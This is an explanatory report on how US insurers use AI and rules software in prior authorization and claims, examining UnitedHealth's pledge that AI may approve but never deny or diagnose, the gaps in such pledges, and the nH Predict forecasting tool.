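# Human review of AI in insurance claims: company limits on automated denials and diagnosis, and whether they hold

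## How insurers decide claims and where AI enters

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss, or for a service that the customer has already received. American health insurers also make many decisions before treatment starts. Under prior authorization, a physician must get the insurer's approval before giving certain kinds of care, or the insurer may refuse to pay. Insurers have used software for parts of both processes for decades. More recently they have added machine learning and language models, and many now say that AI may approve a request or recommend an outcome, but only a person may deny a request. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has such a rule, under which AI may neither deny nor diagnose. What these limits cover depends on where in the process insurers use the software, and on what they mean by "AI" and "deny".

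### A health request

Suppose a patient has had a hip operation and the hospital physician asks the insurer to approve twenty days of rehabilitation in a nursing facility. Hospital staff fill in a request and attach the medical record, and software can help them before the insurer sees anything. A language model cut the time needed to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery from one or two hours to ten minutes in a case study cited in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes).

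At the insurer's intake stage, software turns a faxed request into searchable text, picks out the patient's details and matches them to the member's file. A coverage check then establishes whether the plan includes nursing care, whether the facility is in the plan's network and whether the hospital has completed the form. If any of these conditions isn't met, the insurer can issue an administrative denial, which involves no judgment about the patient's health.

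In a medical-necessity check, the insurer compares the patient's condition with the plan's terms and clinical criteria to decide whether the care is appropriate. Software can check the criteria one by one, estimate recovery time from data on earlier patients, or find the passages in a long record that a nurse or physician should read. Some insurers also screen requests for fraud at about this stage.

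The software then routes each request, either approving it at once or sending it to a person. The states and health plans that MACPAC interviewed said they mainly use automation for this, to speed up simple approvals and pass the rest to someone with the right expertise, such as a pharmacist for a drug request. Some vendors report a median approval time of 29 seconds. A reviewer who receives the hip patient's request can approve it, ask for more documents, approve fewer days or deny it. The insurer then sends a decision letter, which a language model can also draft. Shorter deadlines give insurers another reason to automate. A federal rule now coming into force gives Medicaid plans seven days for a standard decision instead of fourteen, and one plan told MACPAC that it might struggle to meet such deadlines without better automation.

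After the stay, the facility sends its bill, and the insurer decides a second time, now on a claim. Much of this work is auto-adjudication, in which software settles the claim without a person looking at it, often by fixed rules. Insurers also use AI at this stage. In a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together state insurance regulators, companies described models that spot duplicate bills, recommend claims for approval, estimate the risk in expensive claims and select claims for manual review (*Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 2025).

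If the insurer refuses the request or the bill, the patient or physician can appeal. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) notes that patients and physicians can use AI to draft appeals. Some states told MACPAC that they use AI to summarize their reviewers' notes when they respond. Both sides may therefore exchange AI-written text about a decision that a person made or only signed.

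### A property claim

A homeowner whose roof is damaged in a storm files a claim after the loss, so there is no advance approval to request. The claim begins with a notice of loss, usually with photographs. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) describes what can happen next. Software sorts the claim by expected severity, complexity and risk of fraud. It sends simple claims to fast settlement, complicated ones to an adjuster (the employee who assesses a loss) and suspicious ones to an investigator. Some tools check the claimant's language, including tone and hesitation, for signs of fraud. After a hurricane or wildfire, insurers can use aerial images to estimate the damage before anyone visits.

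As in health insurance, the insurer checks coverage, here by asking whether the policy was in force and whether it covers wind. Medical necessity has no direct counterpart. The adjuster determines what caused the damage and what the repair should cost, so many disputes are about the size of the payment. Small, simple claims can go from notice to payment without human involvement, while larger claims and claims on new policies go to people. The actuaries warn that a wrong classification can delay a payout or overload senior adjusters. A homeowner who disagrees with the result can ask the insurer to look again, complain to the state's insurance department or sue, but the dispute doesn't delay anyone's medical treatment. That difference helps explain why the public argument about AI denials has centered on health insurance.

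### Rules, predictive models, language models and agents

Insurers use four kinds of software for this work and often combine several in one process. A fixed rule is an if-then statement written by a person, such as "if the plan has no nursing benefit, refuse the request." A predictive model uses past cases to produce a score or forecast, such as how many days a patient like this one usually needs. A language model works on text, so it can summarize the hospital record or draft the letter. An AI agent is a language-model system that uses other software to carry out several steps, such as fetching the record, checking the policy, updating the file and moving the claim to the next stage.

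Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that mistakes by AI agents can be more serious because one wrong step can set off others before a person notices. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Imsirovic also said that agents in insurance were still mostly in early pilots, and that most of those in use did lower-stakes work such as answering common questions.

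Promises about AI are hardest to apply to software that follows fixed rules. For its survey, NAIC defined AI as models that can simulate learning, distinguished it from standard algorithms that follow preset steps, and excluded scorecards that map a customer's characteristics to a decision in a fixed way. Under a definition like that, if a rules engine refuses the hip patient's request with no person involved, the insurer can truthfully say that AI did not deny it.

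One state told MACPAC that its system automatically denies requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, and tells the physician why and how to resubmit. Yet everyone who told MACPAC about using automation to make decisions said their tools do not issue adverse decisions. These administrative denials are probably harmless most of the time. A patient advocate found a more harmful problem, a serious coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm that had led to denials of care for large numbers of people.

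Health plans, vendors and states asked MACPAC to define rule-based software and machine learning separately, so that regulators do not burden simple tools or let riskier ones through. Physicians' and patients' advocates wanted one broad definition covering both, because rules can also do harm. The first group is right that rules are easier to inspect, since anyone with access to a written rule can read it and find the fault. But patients rarely have that access, and a faulty rule gives the wrong result for everyone who meets its condition. The broad definition is more useful for judging a promise that a person is responsible for every denial, because the patient's position is the same whichever kind of software produced the denial.

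Regulators have not settled on a definition either. Their health survey counted generalized linear models, a statistical method that insurers have used in pricing since the 1990s, as AI, but their earlier car and home surveys did not. The association has also been drafting questions about AI for examiners to ask insurers. The November 2026 draft lets examiners leave out rule-based systems and deterministic algorithms on the ground that regulators already see them in rate filings, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). That reasoning suits pricing, but a rules engine that denies claims does not appear in a rate filing, so an examiner who applied the exclusion broadly could miss it.

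### Bad outcomes that are not denials

The word "deny" can also cover several different actions. The insurer could refuse the hip patient's request entirely. It could approve ten days instead of twenty, or approve the stay and stop paying on day twelve because it judges that the patient has recovered enough. It could take a week to answer while the patient waits in a hospital bed. It could also ask for more documents, which is sometimes reasonable but sometimes only delays a refusal.

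"Adverse determination" is the usual term for a decision to deny, reduce or end coverage. MACPAC counts a partial approval as one, and an early end to payment also qualifies. Delays and requests for documents do not qualify, because they leave no decision to count and often nothing to appeal. A request for documents can still lead to a denial. If the hospital never replies, the file stays incomplete, and a fixed rule can reject an incomplete file without a clinician.

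Some insurers' limits on AI cover reductions and modifications of care as well as denials, which makes them broader than a promise only that AI will not deny care. One company told NAIC that its staff keep the final say in any clinical matter that would lead to "the denial, reduction, or modification of services". Another forbids its contracted physicians and hospitals to use AI for anything that ends in a denial, delay, reduction or modification unless a qualified clinician reviews it. California's and Nebraska's statutes also refer to AI that would "deny, delay, or modify" care, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing by the Kansas legislature's research staff.

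A rule about automated denials can miss much of AI's effect on car insurance claims. In an earlier survey by the commissioners, covered in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*, 135 of 193 car insurers used AI in claims. None used it to deny claims and only nine used it to approve them, but 50 used it to work out settlement amounts. A customer who receives $3,000 for a $5,000 repair has not been denied, so a rule about denials would give that customer no right to a human decision.

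### Four limits, from strict to loose

The limits that insurers set fall into four broad types. They differ in what the software may issue without a person.

| Limit | What software may issue alone | When a person must act |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing that the company counts as AI | At every step that fixed rules do not handle |
| Recommend-only | Nothing | Before every decision, approvals included |
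| Approve-only | Approvals | Before every denial |
| Denial with later review | Approvals and denials | After a denial, perhaps only if the customer objects |

A complete ban is rare among large insurers, though one company's standard contract language, reported in the NAIC survey, bars its vendors from using AI in administrative services without its written consent. A recommend-only tool may only gather facts, or it may also propose an answer. The survey's terms for these are "support" and "augmentation", respectively. The difference matters because a reviewer with a long queue may find it easier to accept a suggested denial than to reach one from the record.

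Health insurers commonly use the approve-only arrangement. One insurer described a model meant to approve a request automatically or send it for normal human review, "and NOT to deny authorizations". MACPAC reports, based on health plans' public information, that most plans do not let automated systems issue adverse decisions. The state that automatically rejects incomplete forms uses the loosest type, since no person has to look at a request until the physician resubmits it.

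This order ranks software by its formal authority, which can differ from its influence on decisions. Under an approve-only rule, the software still determines which requests reach a reviewer, and it may attach a score or summary to them. A recommend-only tool that regularly proposes denials could influence more of them than an approve-only tool that forwards requests without a score or summary. MACPAC notes the risk in both designs that reviewers may not look thoroughly, or that the way a case is presented may push them toward the software's output.

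### Why approvals and denials get different treatment

When software wrongly approves the hip patient's stay, the insurer pays for care it could have refused, but it sees the bills and can change the settings next month because it wrote or bought the software. The patient bears the consequences of a wrongful denial, despite having had no say in the software's design and perhaps not knowing it was involved. *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), an American Medical Association presentation to state legislators, quotes a KFF survey in which 26% of patients with denied claims had significant delays in treatment and 24% could not get the recommended care.

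Appeals are a safeguard only against mistaken denials, because nobody appeals an approval, and few people use them. Carroll also cites KFF's finding that in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that the government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare, patients and physicians appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials and won 81.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed fewer than one denial in ten. The high success rate does not show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong, because people presumably appeal the stronger cases, but with so few appeals, an insurer can make many mistaken denials and hear about few of them. In the medical association's survey, only 20% of physicians said they always appeal; the others blamed poor odds, lack of staff or a patient who could not wait.

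Wrong approvals also harm people, because everyone who pays premiums shares the cost and some patients undergo unnecessary treatment. MACPAC cites estimates of waste in American health care ranging from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, and some studies have found that prior authorization lowers costs without harming quality. An insurer that automates only approvals accepts some of that waste in exchange for speed. That choice is easy to defend because the insurer can audit approvals afterwards, while a patient cannot get back the weeks a denial delayed treatment.

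### How widely insurers use AI

The best count of health insurers using AI comes from the commissioners' survey, in which 84% of the 93 companies that responded were using AI or machine learning somewhere in the business. Sixteen states ran the survey online from November 2024 to January 2025 under their legal power to examine insurers (NAIC, 2025). It covered individual, employer and student plans but not Medicare Advantage, the source of several of the best-known disputes over AI denials.

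Among the 76 companies that sell individual plans, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 already had it in production. Nine (12%) were using, planning or exploring it for denial, and four had it in production. The report's summary overstates this finding when it lists 12% of companies as ones that "use AI for denying prior authorizations", since five of the nine were still at the research stage. The figures also don't show whether a person signs the denials at the other four. For large-employer plans, 45 companies answered yes for approval and five for denial.

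*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, the regulators' summary memo (Humphreys, 2025), reports the often-cited figures for AI in production, which are 62% for claims adjudication and 29% for prior authorization. These percentages appear to exclude companies with no plans for AI in the area. Of all 93 companies, 31 (a third) had AI in production for claims adjudication and 18 (about a fifth) had it for prior authorization. These counts are also uncertain, because 18 is inconsistent with the 29 companies that reported AI in production for approvals in individual plans alone.

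The regulators also asked what share of each company's algorithms runs with no human involvement. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero, 21 were 5%, and two were 75%. One respondent called the question badly worded and asked whether it included Outlook's spelling checker. This ambiguity is a fair reason not to read much into the numbers.

Later evidence is thinner. DataSpring's *2025 Index AI Module* (2025), an industry survey, found that nearly 60% of medical plans use AI and that over two-thirds (which must mean two-thirds of the plans already using AI) use it for prior authorization and fraud detection. Twelve states have been testing the commissioners' examination questions on insurers since March 2026, and the trial may eventually produce counts of AI models by function. In interviews published in June 2026, MACPAC found that every participating state agency and health plan used automation, most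 often fixed rules that apply clinical criteria. It also reported that no study had yet compared rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation.

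## UnitedHealth's rule that AI may approve but not deny or diagnose

UnitedHealth Group has two main parts. UnitedHealthcare sells insurance, while Optum employs physicians, manages drug benefits and sells software to hospitals and other insurers. The group applies the same approve-only rule to AI in both. "We only approve using AI," said Sandeep Dadlani, who runs the technology business, Optum Insight, when reporters visited the headquarters near Minneapolis in June 2026. "We never deny using AI." On diagnosis he said, "We are not getting into diagnostic AI." Both remarks appear in The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026), an article on the group's AI investment plans for 2026 and 2027.

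### How executives and the written policy word the rule

In July the chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Taken literally, this contradicts Dadlani, because software that approves a request has determined the outcome. DeVeydt was probably describing the same rule loosely, and the article paraphrases him rather than quoting him.

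Two colleagues were more precise on that month's earnings call, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. Tim Noel, the head of UnitedHealthcare, said that if the company does not authorize a service, "that decision will ultimately be made by a clinician." Patrick Conway, the head of Optum, said the whole group follows the principle that when something is not approved, "we have a human look at that." Under Noel's wording, a nurse or physician would have to decide the hip patient's case, whereas Conway's would allow any employee to confirm the refusal after glancing at the file.

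The written policy is closer to Noel's version. UnitedHealthcare's *Utilization Management Program Description* (2024) requires physicians or comparable clinical reviewers to make all "clinical adverse determinations." (Utilization management is the industry's name for deciding which care to cover.) For mental health care, a board-certified psychiatrist or a panel that includes one must make the decision. Because the rule specifies who must decide, it applies whether or not a rules engine counts as AI. However, the word "clinical" excludes administrative denials. The policy is broader for prescription drugs, where a licensed physician or pharmacist must issue every denial, including those that follow an automated review.

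The executives' rule also covers claims. In May 2025 Dadlani said that "AI is never used to deny a claim" and that a claim which does not qualify for approval "goes up to a human agent," who makes the final decision. The interview, *UnitedHealth CTO says AI investments can help a health care system* (Kell, 2025), is the source of some often-repeated figures. Software settles about 90% of claims. Staff review the other 10%, mostly because of clerical problems such as missing details, and approve 98% of those. By these figures, staff deny about two of every 1,000 claims.

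A denial rate of one claim in 500 would be very low, but the figures support it only if the software pays all 900 claims it settles. Auto-adjudication can also end in a refusal or a reduced payment. Dadlani's description implies that software refuses no claims, but he gave no count of automated refusals or reduced payments. The figures cover only claims, not prior authorization requests.

Dadlani planned to further raise the share of claims handled automatically by using AI to fill in missing information. This could spare patients some refusals over incomplete files. But AI would then supply facts used to decide claims, and a wrong fact could lead to a wrong payment or a needless review.

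### Whether every claim runs through AI

PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business* (2026), a report on the July earnings call, states that every claim UnitedHealth processes and every prior authorization it reviews now runs through AI. No executive said this in the transcript. It is the outlet's own summary, and it goes somewhat further than the evidence. Noel said that "virtually every provider and consumer interaction uses AI," a category that includes phone calls and chats. Stephen Hemsley, the chief executive, described AI as the future "operating infrastructure" for virtually everything the group does.

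Even if AI does look at every request first, that would be consistent with the approve-only rule, since software can hardly pick out the requests it may approve without looking at the rest. But for patients, it would mean that every request a clinician denies is one the software has already assessed and not approved.

Some of the company's other statements are harder to reconcile with this. Eric Hausman, a UnitedHealth spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the company does not use AI for "adverse coverage decisions." That is true only if using AI "for" a decision means having it make the decision. If software reads the record, sends the request to a physician and perhaps summarizes the case, the company has used AI in reaching the decision, even though a person made it.

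UnitedHealth also promises employers who buy its plans that AI must support human-led work and not replace it, according to UnitedHealthcare's *AI for better care*. Noel plans to process 80% of prior authorization requests in real time by the end of 2027, in what he called a "touchless environment." Approving a request without human involvement replaces a reviewer's work. Few patients will object to such approvals, but they show that the general promise to employers is looser than the specific rule on denials.

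Noel also said the company now automates "very complex claims" that it never expected to automate. A hospital bill, for instance, may list dozens of items, and the insurer may pay for some and reduce the payment for others. The executives' statements do not cover such reductions.

### What counts as diagnosis

Diagnostic AI would identify, or help identify, the illness or injury behind a patient's symptoms from a scan, a blood test or the patient's own description. Dadlani described the same limit in 2025, when he told Kell that UnitedHealth does not use AI for clinical diagnosis and does not expect it to replace doctors. But he also said, "We will be very cautious when we get into more clinical use cases." The limit therefore sounds like a description of current plans, which could change.

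The limit on diagnosis gives little protection in a typical coverage dispute. The insurer and the hospital agree that the hip patient had an operation but disagree about whether the patient needs ten or twenty days in a nursing facility, which is a question of medical necessity. Software can forecast the patient's recovery time without making a diagnosis, and that forecast is directly relevant to how many days the patient needs. The limit matters more at Optum Health, UnitedHealth's care delivery business, where a diagnostic error could lead to the wrong treatment.

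According to Dadlani, almost 99% of the group's AI applications are administrative rather than clinical. The group uses more than a thousand applications, so the remaining 1% is more than ten. The percentage counts each application once, however many people use it. Optum's system for listening to appointments and writing the physician's notes, for instance, counts as one application, though 70% of Optum's employed clinicians already have access to it.

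The company also decides which applications are administrative, and the distinction is unclear. On the earnings call, Conway described the note-writing system as "clinical support." He put another tool, which summarizes cases for nurses and makes their work 40% faster, under administrative efficiency. The Spokesman-Review described AI that reads chart summaries aloud to nurses as they drive to patients' homes. Such a summary affects what the nurse knows on arrival, even though it makes no diagnosis. If it leaves out a recent fall or a change of medication, the nurse may miss a problem that the full chart would have shown. A reviewer who reads a summary before ruling on a request runs the same risk.

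Coding is another borderline case. Optum Insight sells AI-enabled coding, which turns a medical record into the standard codes that a bill needs, including a code for each diagnosis. When a physician has written "type 2 diabetes" and the software finds the matching code, the work is clerical. But if software flagged an abnormal blood test and suggested a code for kidney disease that nobody had recorded, it would come close to proposing a diagnosis, even if a physician had to accept the suggestion. "Administrative" is a poor description of a tool that can do this. An added diagnosis can also affect payment, because the government pays a Medicare Advantage plan more for a member with more recorded illnesses.

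UnitedHealth Group's own publicity makes the limit on diagnosis even less clear. Its *Ensuring responsible use of AI in health care* lists "improving the accuracy of a diagnosis" first among the ways AI is already helping, followed by better prediction of a patient's response to treatment. The page has no date and may describe health care in general or an earlier strategy. Still, a patient who reads it beside Dadlani's remark could not tell whether the group uses AI in diagnosis. A published definition of diagnosis, with examples of what does and does not count, would fix this.

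### How the company enforces its rule

UnitedHealth has published six principles for AI, covering reliability, fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and continuous improvement. Under accountability, the principle closest to the rule on denials, the company promises that AI "will not replace clinical judgement." None of the six explicitly bars automated denials, so the executives' statements are more specific than the principles meant to govern the software.

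A review board that includes clinicians, ethicists, technologists, lawyers and privacy specialists decides which AI applications may go into use. The company's website describes the members as senior leaders, while Kell reported that some come from outside the company. The board reviews hundreds of proposed uses a month, so it presumably spends little time on most of them, which would be reasonable if nearly all are as routine as a search tool for finding a doctor. Each business unit also reviews its AI monthly, and the group's chief information officers meet every quarter to monitor how AI is used.

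Alerts warn staff if a running model drifts, meaning that its results change over time, often because the patients or the data have changed. Dadlani told reporters that the company has occasionally had to withdraw a model because of unintended behavior, which is modest evidence that the monitoring leads to action. But a drift alert compares a model's current results with its earlier ones, so it would not catch a model that has been too strict from the start.

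The written policy has further controls on the reviewers themselves:

- Medical directors take part at least once a year in exercises that test whether different reviewers apply the criteria consistently.
- The company may not base reviewers' pay on the number or type of denials they issue.
- A different physician, in the same or a similar specialty as the treating one, handles an appeal.

These rules are sensible for the problems they address. The consistency test would catch a reviewer who is much harsher than the others, but not a whole team that accepts the software's recommendations too readily, because its members would agree with one another. The rule on pay removes one reason to deny care, although managers can also apply pressure through workloads and performance reviews. A Senate investigation found that some insurers' employees may have felt pressure to follow machine recommendations.

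UnitedHealth has not published enough information for outsiders to judge how well these controls work. It has not released the results of its internal AI audits, any record of sanctions for breaking the rule, or the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. It also has not identified the models it withdrew or explained what they did wrong. The board and the alerts are evidence of effort, but their effect on denials is unknown.

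The gap is common in the industry. Many insurers do not document the accuracy of their models or test them for bias, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. In Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, argues that insurers object to being unfairly vilified but have not shared the information that would support their case.

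### What outside reviewers and senators asked

UnitedHealth has paid for two outside reviews of how it manages care. For the one it released in December 2025, the consulting firm FTI looked at 62 external regulatory audits of the insurer's Medicare, Medicaid and commercial plans. UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context* reports 100% compliance with accreditation benchmarks in Medicaid and commercial plans but gives no matching figure for Medicare.

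The November 2026 review covered medical policies, the documents that set out when the insurer will cover a treatment. FTI and Rubrum Advising, a physician-led firm, compared UnitedHealthcare's methods with outside standards and examined nine sample policies. All nine met the review's criteria and were supported by clinical research. The reviewers recommended clearer writing and better documentation, partly because the policies are so long and dense that they are hard for physicians and patients to use.

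The review did not examine how staff or software apply the policies (Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*). It also excluded individual coverage decisions, drug and mental health policies, costs, and whether the company's searches of the medical literature were complete (Singh, *UnitedHealthcare Policy Assessment Urges Clearer Provider Guidance*). A sound policy on nursing care would not help the hip patient if the reviewer misread the record or relied on a summary that misread it. The review therefore provides no evidence for or against the claim that people make the denials. Hemsley writes in *A message from our CEO* that the group will continue to commission independent reviews and publish the results, so a study of actual decisions could still follow.

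In an October 2025 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025), Richard Blumenthal, its senior Democrat, asked Noel whether it was still UnitedHealthcare's policy that AI cannot make final adverse determinations in Medicare Advantage. He also asked which predictive technologies the company used, how it used them and with what limits, and about policies introduced since October 2024 to stop such technologies "from unduly influencing the work of human clinicians."

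Blumenthal gave the company eight days to answer. The following July, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) repeated his questions in a longer letter, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley also signed. That letter cites the earlier one but mentions no reply. The subcommittee requested copies of each policy on undue influence, all records of complaints about algorithms, and the number of reviewers of post-acute care requests who are medical doctors, all by July 28.

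Noel restated the rule on the earnings call in the same week as the second letter. The statement answered, in general terms, who makes the decision. It did not address undue influence, which is the harder question because a company can require a clinician to decide on every denial and still strongly influence that decision.

UnitedHealth could also change the rule, and it has at least considered technology that would go further. Its subsidiaries have filed patents on software that could write a prior authorization request, approve or deny it, appeal a denial and review the appeal. Health Care Uncovered described the filings in October 2026 in a summary of a white paper by the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, an advocacy group that is highly critical of private insurers. The group acknowledges that a patent does not show that a company uses the technology. Firms often patent things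 they never build, and the filings may cover both sides of these disputes because Optum has customers on both. The patents are not evidence that UnitedHealth breaks its rule, but they do suggest that the main obstacles to automated denial are now policy and law rather than technical difficulty.

### What other insurers promise

UnitedHealth has said more about its limit than most of its competitors. Cigna spokesperson Justine Sessions told Healthcare Brew that the company does not use AI to deny claims, and TechTarget reports similar assurances from Aetna. Humana did not answer Healthcare Brew's questions, but all three companies in the Senate investigation (Humana, UnitedHealthcare, and Aetna's owner, CVS) told investigators that human reviewers had to make final denials. Elevance, which runs Blue Cross plans in many states, does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge.

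Two companies better known for life, disability and dental insurance make broader statements. Guardian Life promises human oversight of each AI model and says it is exploring the use of AI to automate claims. Laura Money, head of technology at the Canadian insurer Sun Life, says AI "elevates our team's judgment, it doesn't replace it." In the table, quotation marks show a company's own words, and the other entries paraphrase the company or its spokesperson.

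| Company | Stated limit | Decisions covered | Who must decide | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | "We never deny using AI" | Denials of care and claims | A clinician for care, a "human agent" for claims | Its own review board and audits |
| Cigna | AI does not deny claims | Denials of claims | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aetna | AI never denies claims or care | Denials of care and claims | Not stated | Not stated |
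| Humana | Final denials come from people | Final denials in Medicare Advantage | A human reviewer | Not stated |
| Elevance | No comparable pledge | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Guardian | "Human oversight over each AI model" | None specifically | Not stated | Its own testing and monitoring |
| Sun Life | AI "doesn't replace" judgment | None specifically | Not stated | Its own governance |

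Cigna's and Aetna's statements describe what the companies do now but don't specify who makes a denial, what that person must read first, or whether fixed rules count as AI. Guardian's principles would allow a model to refuse disability payments if it was accurate, explainable and overseen by a person, which could mean checking its error rate every month without ever seeing an individual claim. Sun Life's statement describes the company's general attitude, and most of its examples concern meeting notes and document searches.

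No company in the table offers independent verification of its limit on AI. For most of them, a customer has only a spokesperson's statement and cannot check whether the company kept to it.

### The routing objection

Stacie Sutter, a vice president at Ensemble Health Partners, accepts insurers' claim that AI does not issue denials. But she objects, TechTarget reports, that the software determines which requests reach a clinician and what condition they arrive in. "Technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway," she says. A request that the software holds back can be denied, unlike one it approves at once, and the physician's office may not know why it was held.

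Staff must therefore either spend extra time adding clinical detail to every request, hoping more will pass automatically, or send the usual documents and accept a higher risk of delay or denial. Insurers often treat their criteria as proprietary, and the criteria can change. "We're pitching to a black box," Sutter says. She wants insurers to disclose what determines routing and to publish approval, denial and overturn rates for each group of requests, by specialty.

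Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and physicians, so Sutter speaks for the side that loses money when an insurer refuses to pay. But she does not oppose automation. Ensemble is working with a national insurer to process radiology requests without staff on either side having to handle them, and she reports a 92% success rate, with answers within an hour. The project works because both sides know what information a request must contain, and this supports her argument for disclosure.

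The insurers' public replies mostly do not address routing. A spokesperson for the trade group AHIP told Stateline's *AI vs. AI* that health plans are committed to using AI responsibly and that it makes claims management faster and more effective. UnitedHealth referred Stateline to its review board. The company's figures are a better defense. It requires prior authorization for only 2% of medical services, approves about 92% of those requests within 24 hours, and will drop the requirement for 30% of those services by the end of 2026, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealthcare to cut prior authorization for 30% of services*. Cutting the number of requests leaves fewer to deny, which suggests that the company does not want AI mainly to increase denials.

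Sutter's argument also has a logical answer. Without the software, a person would review every request, so sending the difficult ones to a person creates no new risk of denial, and patients whose requests are approved automatically are better off. Routing can do harm only if the review itself changes. The reviewer may take the lack of automatic approval as a sign that something is wrong, or a summary or score attached to the file may emphasize the reasons for refusal. A reviewer who now sees only doubtful requests may also become more suspicious of every request.

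Sutter says she is not accusing physicians of bias, which weakens her argument because the harm depends on reviewers responding to the routing in some way. They plausibly do, and researchers have tested how people respond to machine advice in other settings. But the routing could also have the opposite effect, because a reviewer with fewer files has more time for each one and can telephone the physician instead of denying a request for lack of information. The outcome depends largely on whether the insurer lets reviewers keep the time that automation saves or fills it with more cases.

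### An invented example with 1,000 requests

A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on the reviewers. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 prior authorization requests a month. At first, its reviewers read them all and deny 100, including 10 of the 700 simplest requests and 90 of the 300 harder ones. The insurer then has software approve the 700 simplest requests automatically, which eliminates those 10 denials, and sends the other 300 to reviewers. The table shows four ways reviewers might handle the 300 harder requests.

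| How reviewers treat the 300 | Denials | Share of the 300 | Compared with 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use the time saved to get missing information | 60 | 20% | 40 fewer |
| They judge exactly as before | 90 | 30% | 10 fewer |
| They become slightly stricter | 100 | 33% | No change |
| They treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning | 150 | 50% | 50 more |

The break-even point is the old denial rate divided by the share of requests that still go to a person, which here is 10% divided by 30%, or about 33%. If reviewers used to deny 30% of the harder requests, they need to become only slightly stricter to cancel the gain from automatic approval. In all four cases, the insurer could truthfully announce that AI approved 700 requests and denied none, and that a clinician made every denial.

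The more requests the software approves, the fewer reviewers can deny. If it approved 900 of 1,000 requests, reviewers would have to deny all of the remaining 100 to match the old total of denials. This counts in favor of insurers with very high automatic approval rates, and UnitedHealth may be one. Conway said on the earnings call that its AI-powered prior authorization system achieves 96% approval on the first pass. If that applied to all requests, only 40 in 1,000 would reach a reviewer, so denials could not exceed 40.

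The 96% figure probably covers only requests that come through Optum's digital system. If AI were already approving 96% of all requests at once, Noel would have little reason to set a goal of 80% in real time by the end of 2027. A high average can also hide frequent denials of one kind of care. Federal inspectors found that UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, as the senators noted in their July letter.

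Denial rates can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the invented insurer stops requiring prior authorization for 300 of the 700 simple requests. It now receives 700 requests a month and still denies the same 90. Its denial rate rises from 9% to almost 13%, although no patient is worse off and 300 no longer have to ask. Counting denials per thousand members, by type of care and from before the software arrived, would avoid this problem.

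## nH Predict and UnitedHealth's automated authorization: what outside investigators found

Outsiders have examined UnitedHealth's approve-only rule most closely in post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that follows a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care and also works for other Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but courts and government investigators still use the old name. NaviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, is the best-known algorithm in the debate over AI denials. A Senate subcommittee and federal inspectors have studied naviHealth's denials, and patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over the tool. Much of the evidence concerns naviHealth or prior authorization in general rather than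 nH Predict.

### From forecast to coverage decision

The most detailed description of the tool is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed in one of the lawsuits. nH Predict compares a new patient with similar earlier patients. People suing Humana allege that it uses the patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). The tool estimates how many days the patient will spend in a nursing facility, how much therapy they will need there and how much function they will regain. It also estimates their risk of returning to the hospital and the help they will need after discharge, and shows where similar patients went next.

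Suppose the hip patient has entered a nursing facility and the tool forecasts a stay of 17 days. A naviHealth care coordinator, a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist, can use the forecast to arrange home care and safety equipment in time and to choose the date of the next medical-necessity review. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical director, who is a physician, can deny care and end coverage. If that happens, the patient gets a notice but receives a detailed explanation only after filing an appeal.

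UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports "to deny care to members or to make adverse medical necessity coverage determinations." It said medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast, and coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the review dates. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join.

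On this account, nH Predict has less formal authority than the approve-only rule allows, since it can't approve anything either. But its forecast can affect when coverage ends, because the review is when naviHealth can stop paying. If the coordinator schedules the hip patient's review for day 16, the patient could lose coverage on day 17, whereas with a review on day 20 the plan pays for at least three more days, whatever the physician decides.

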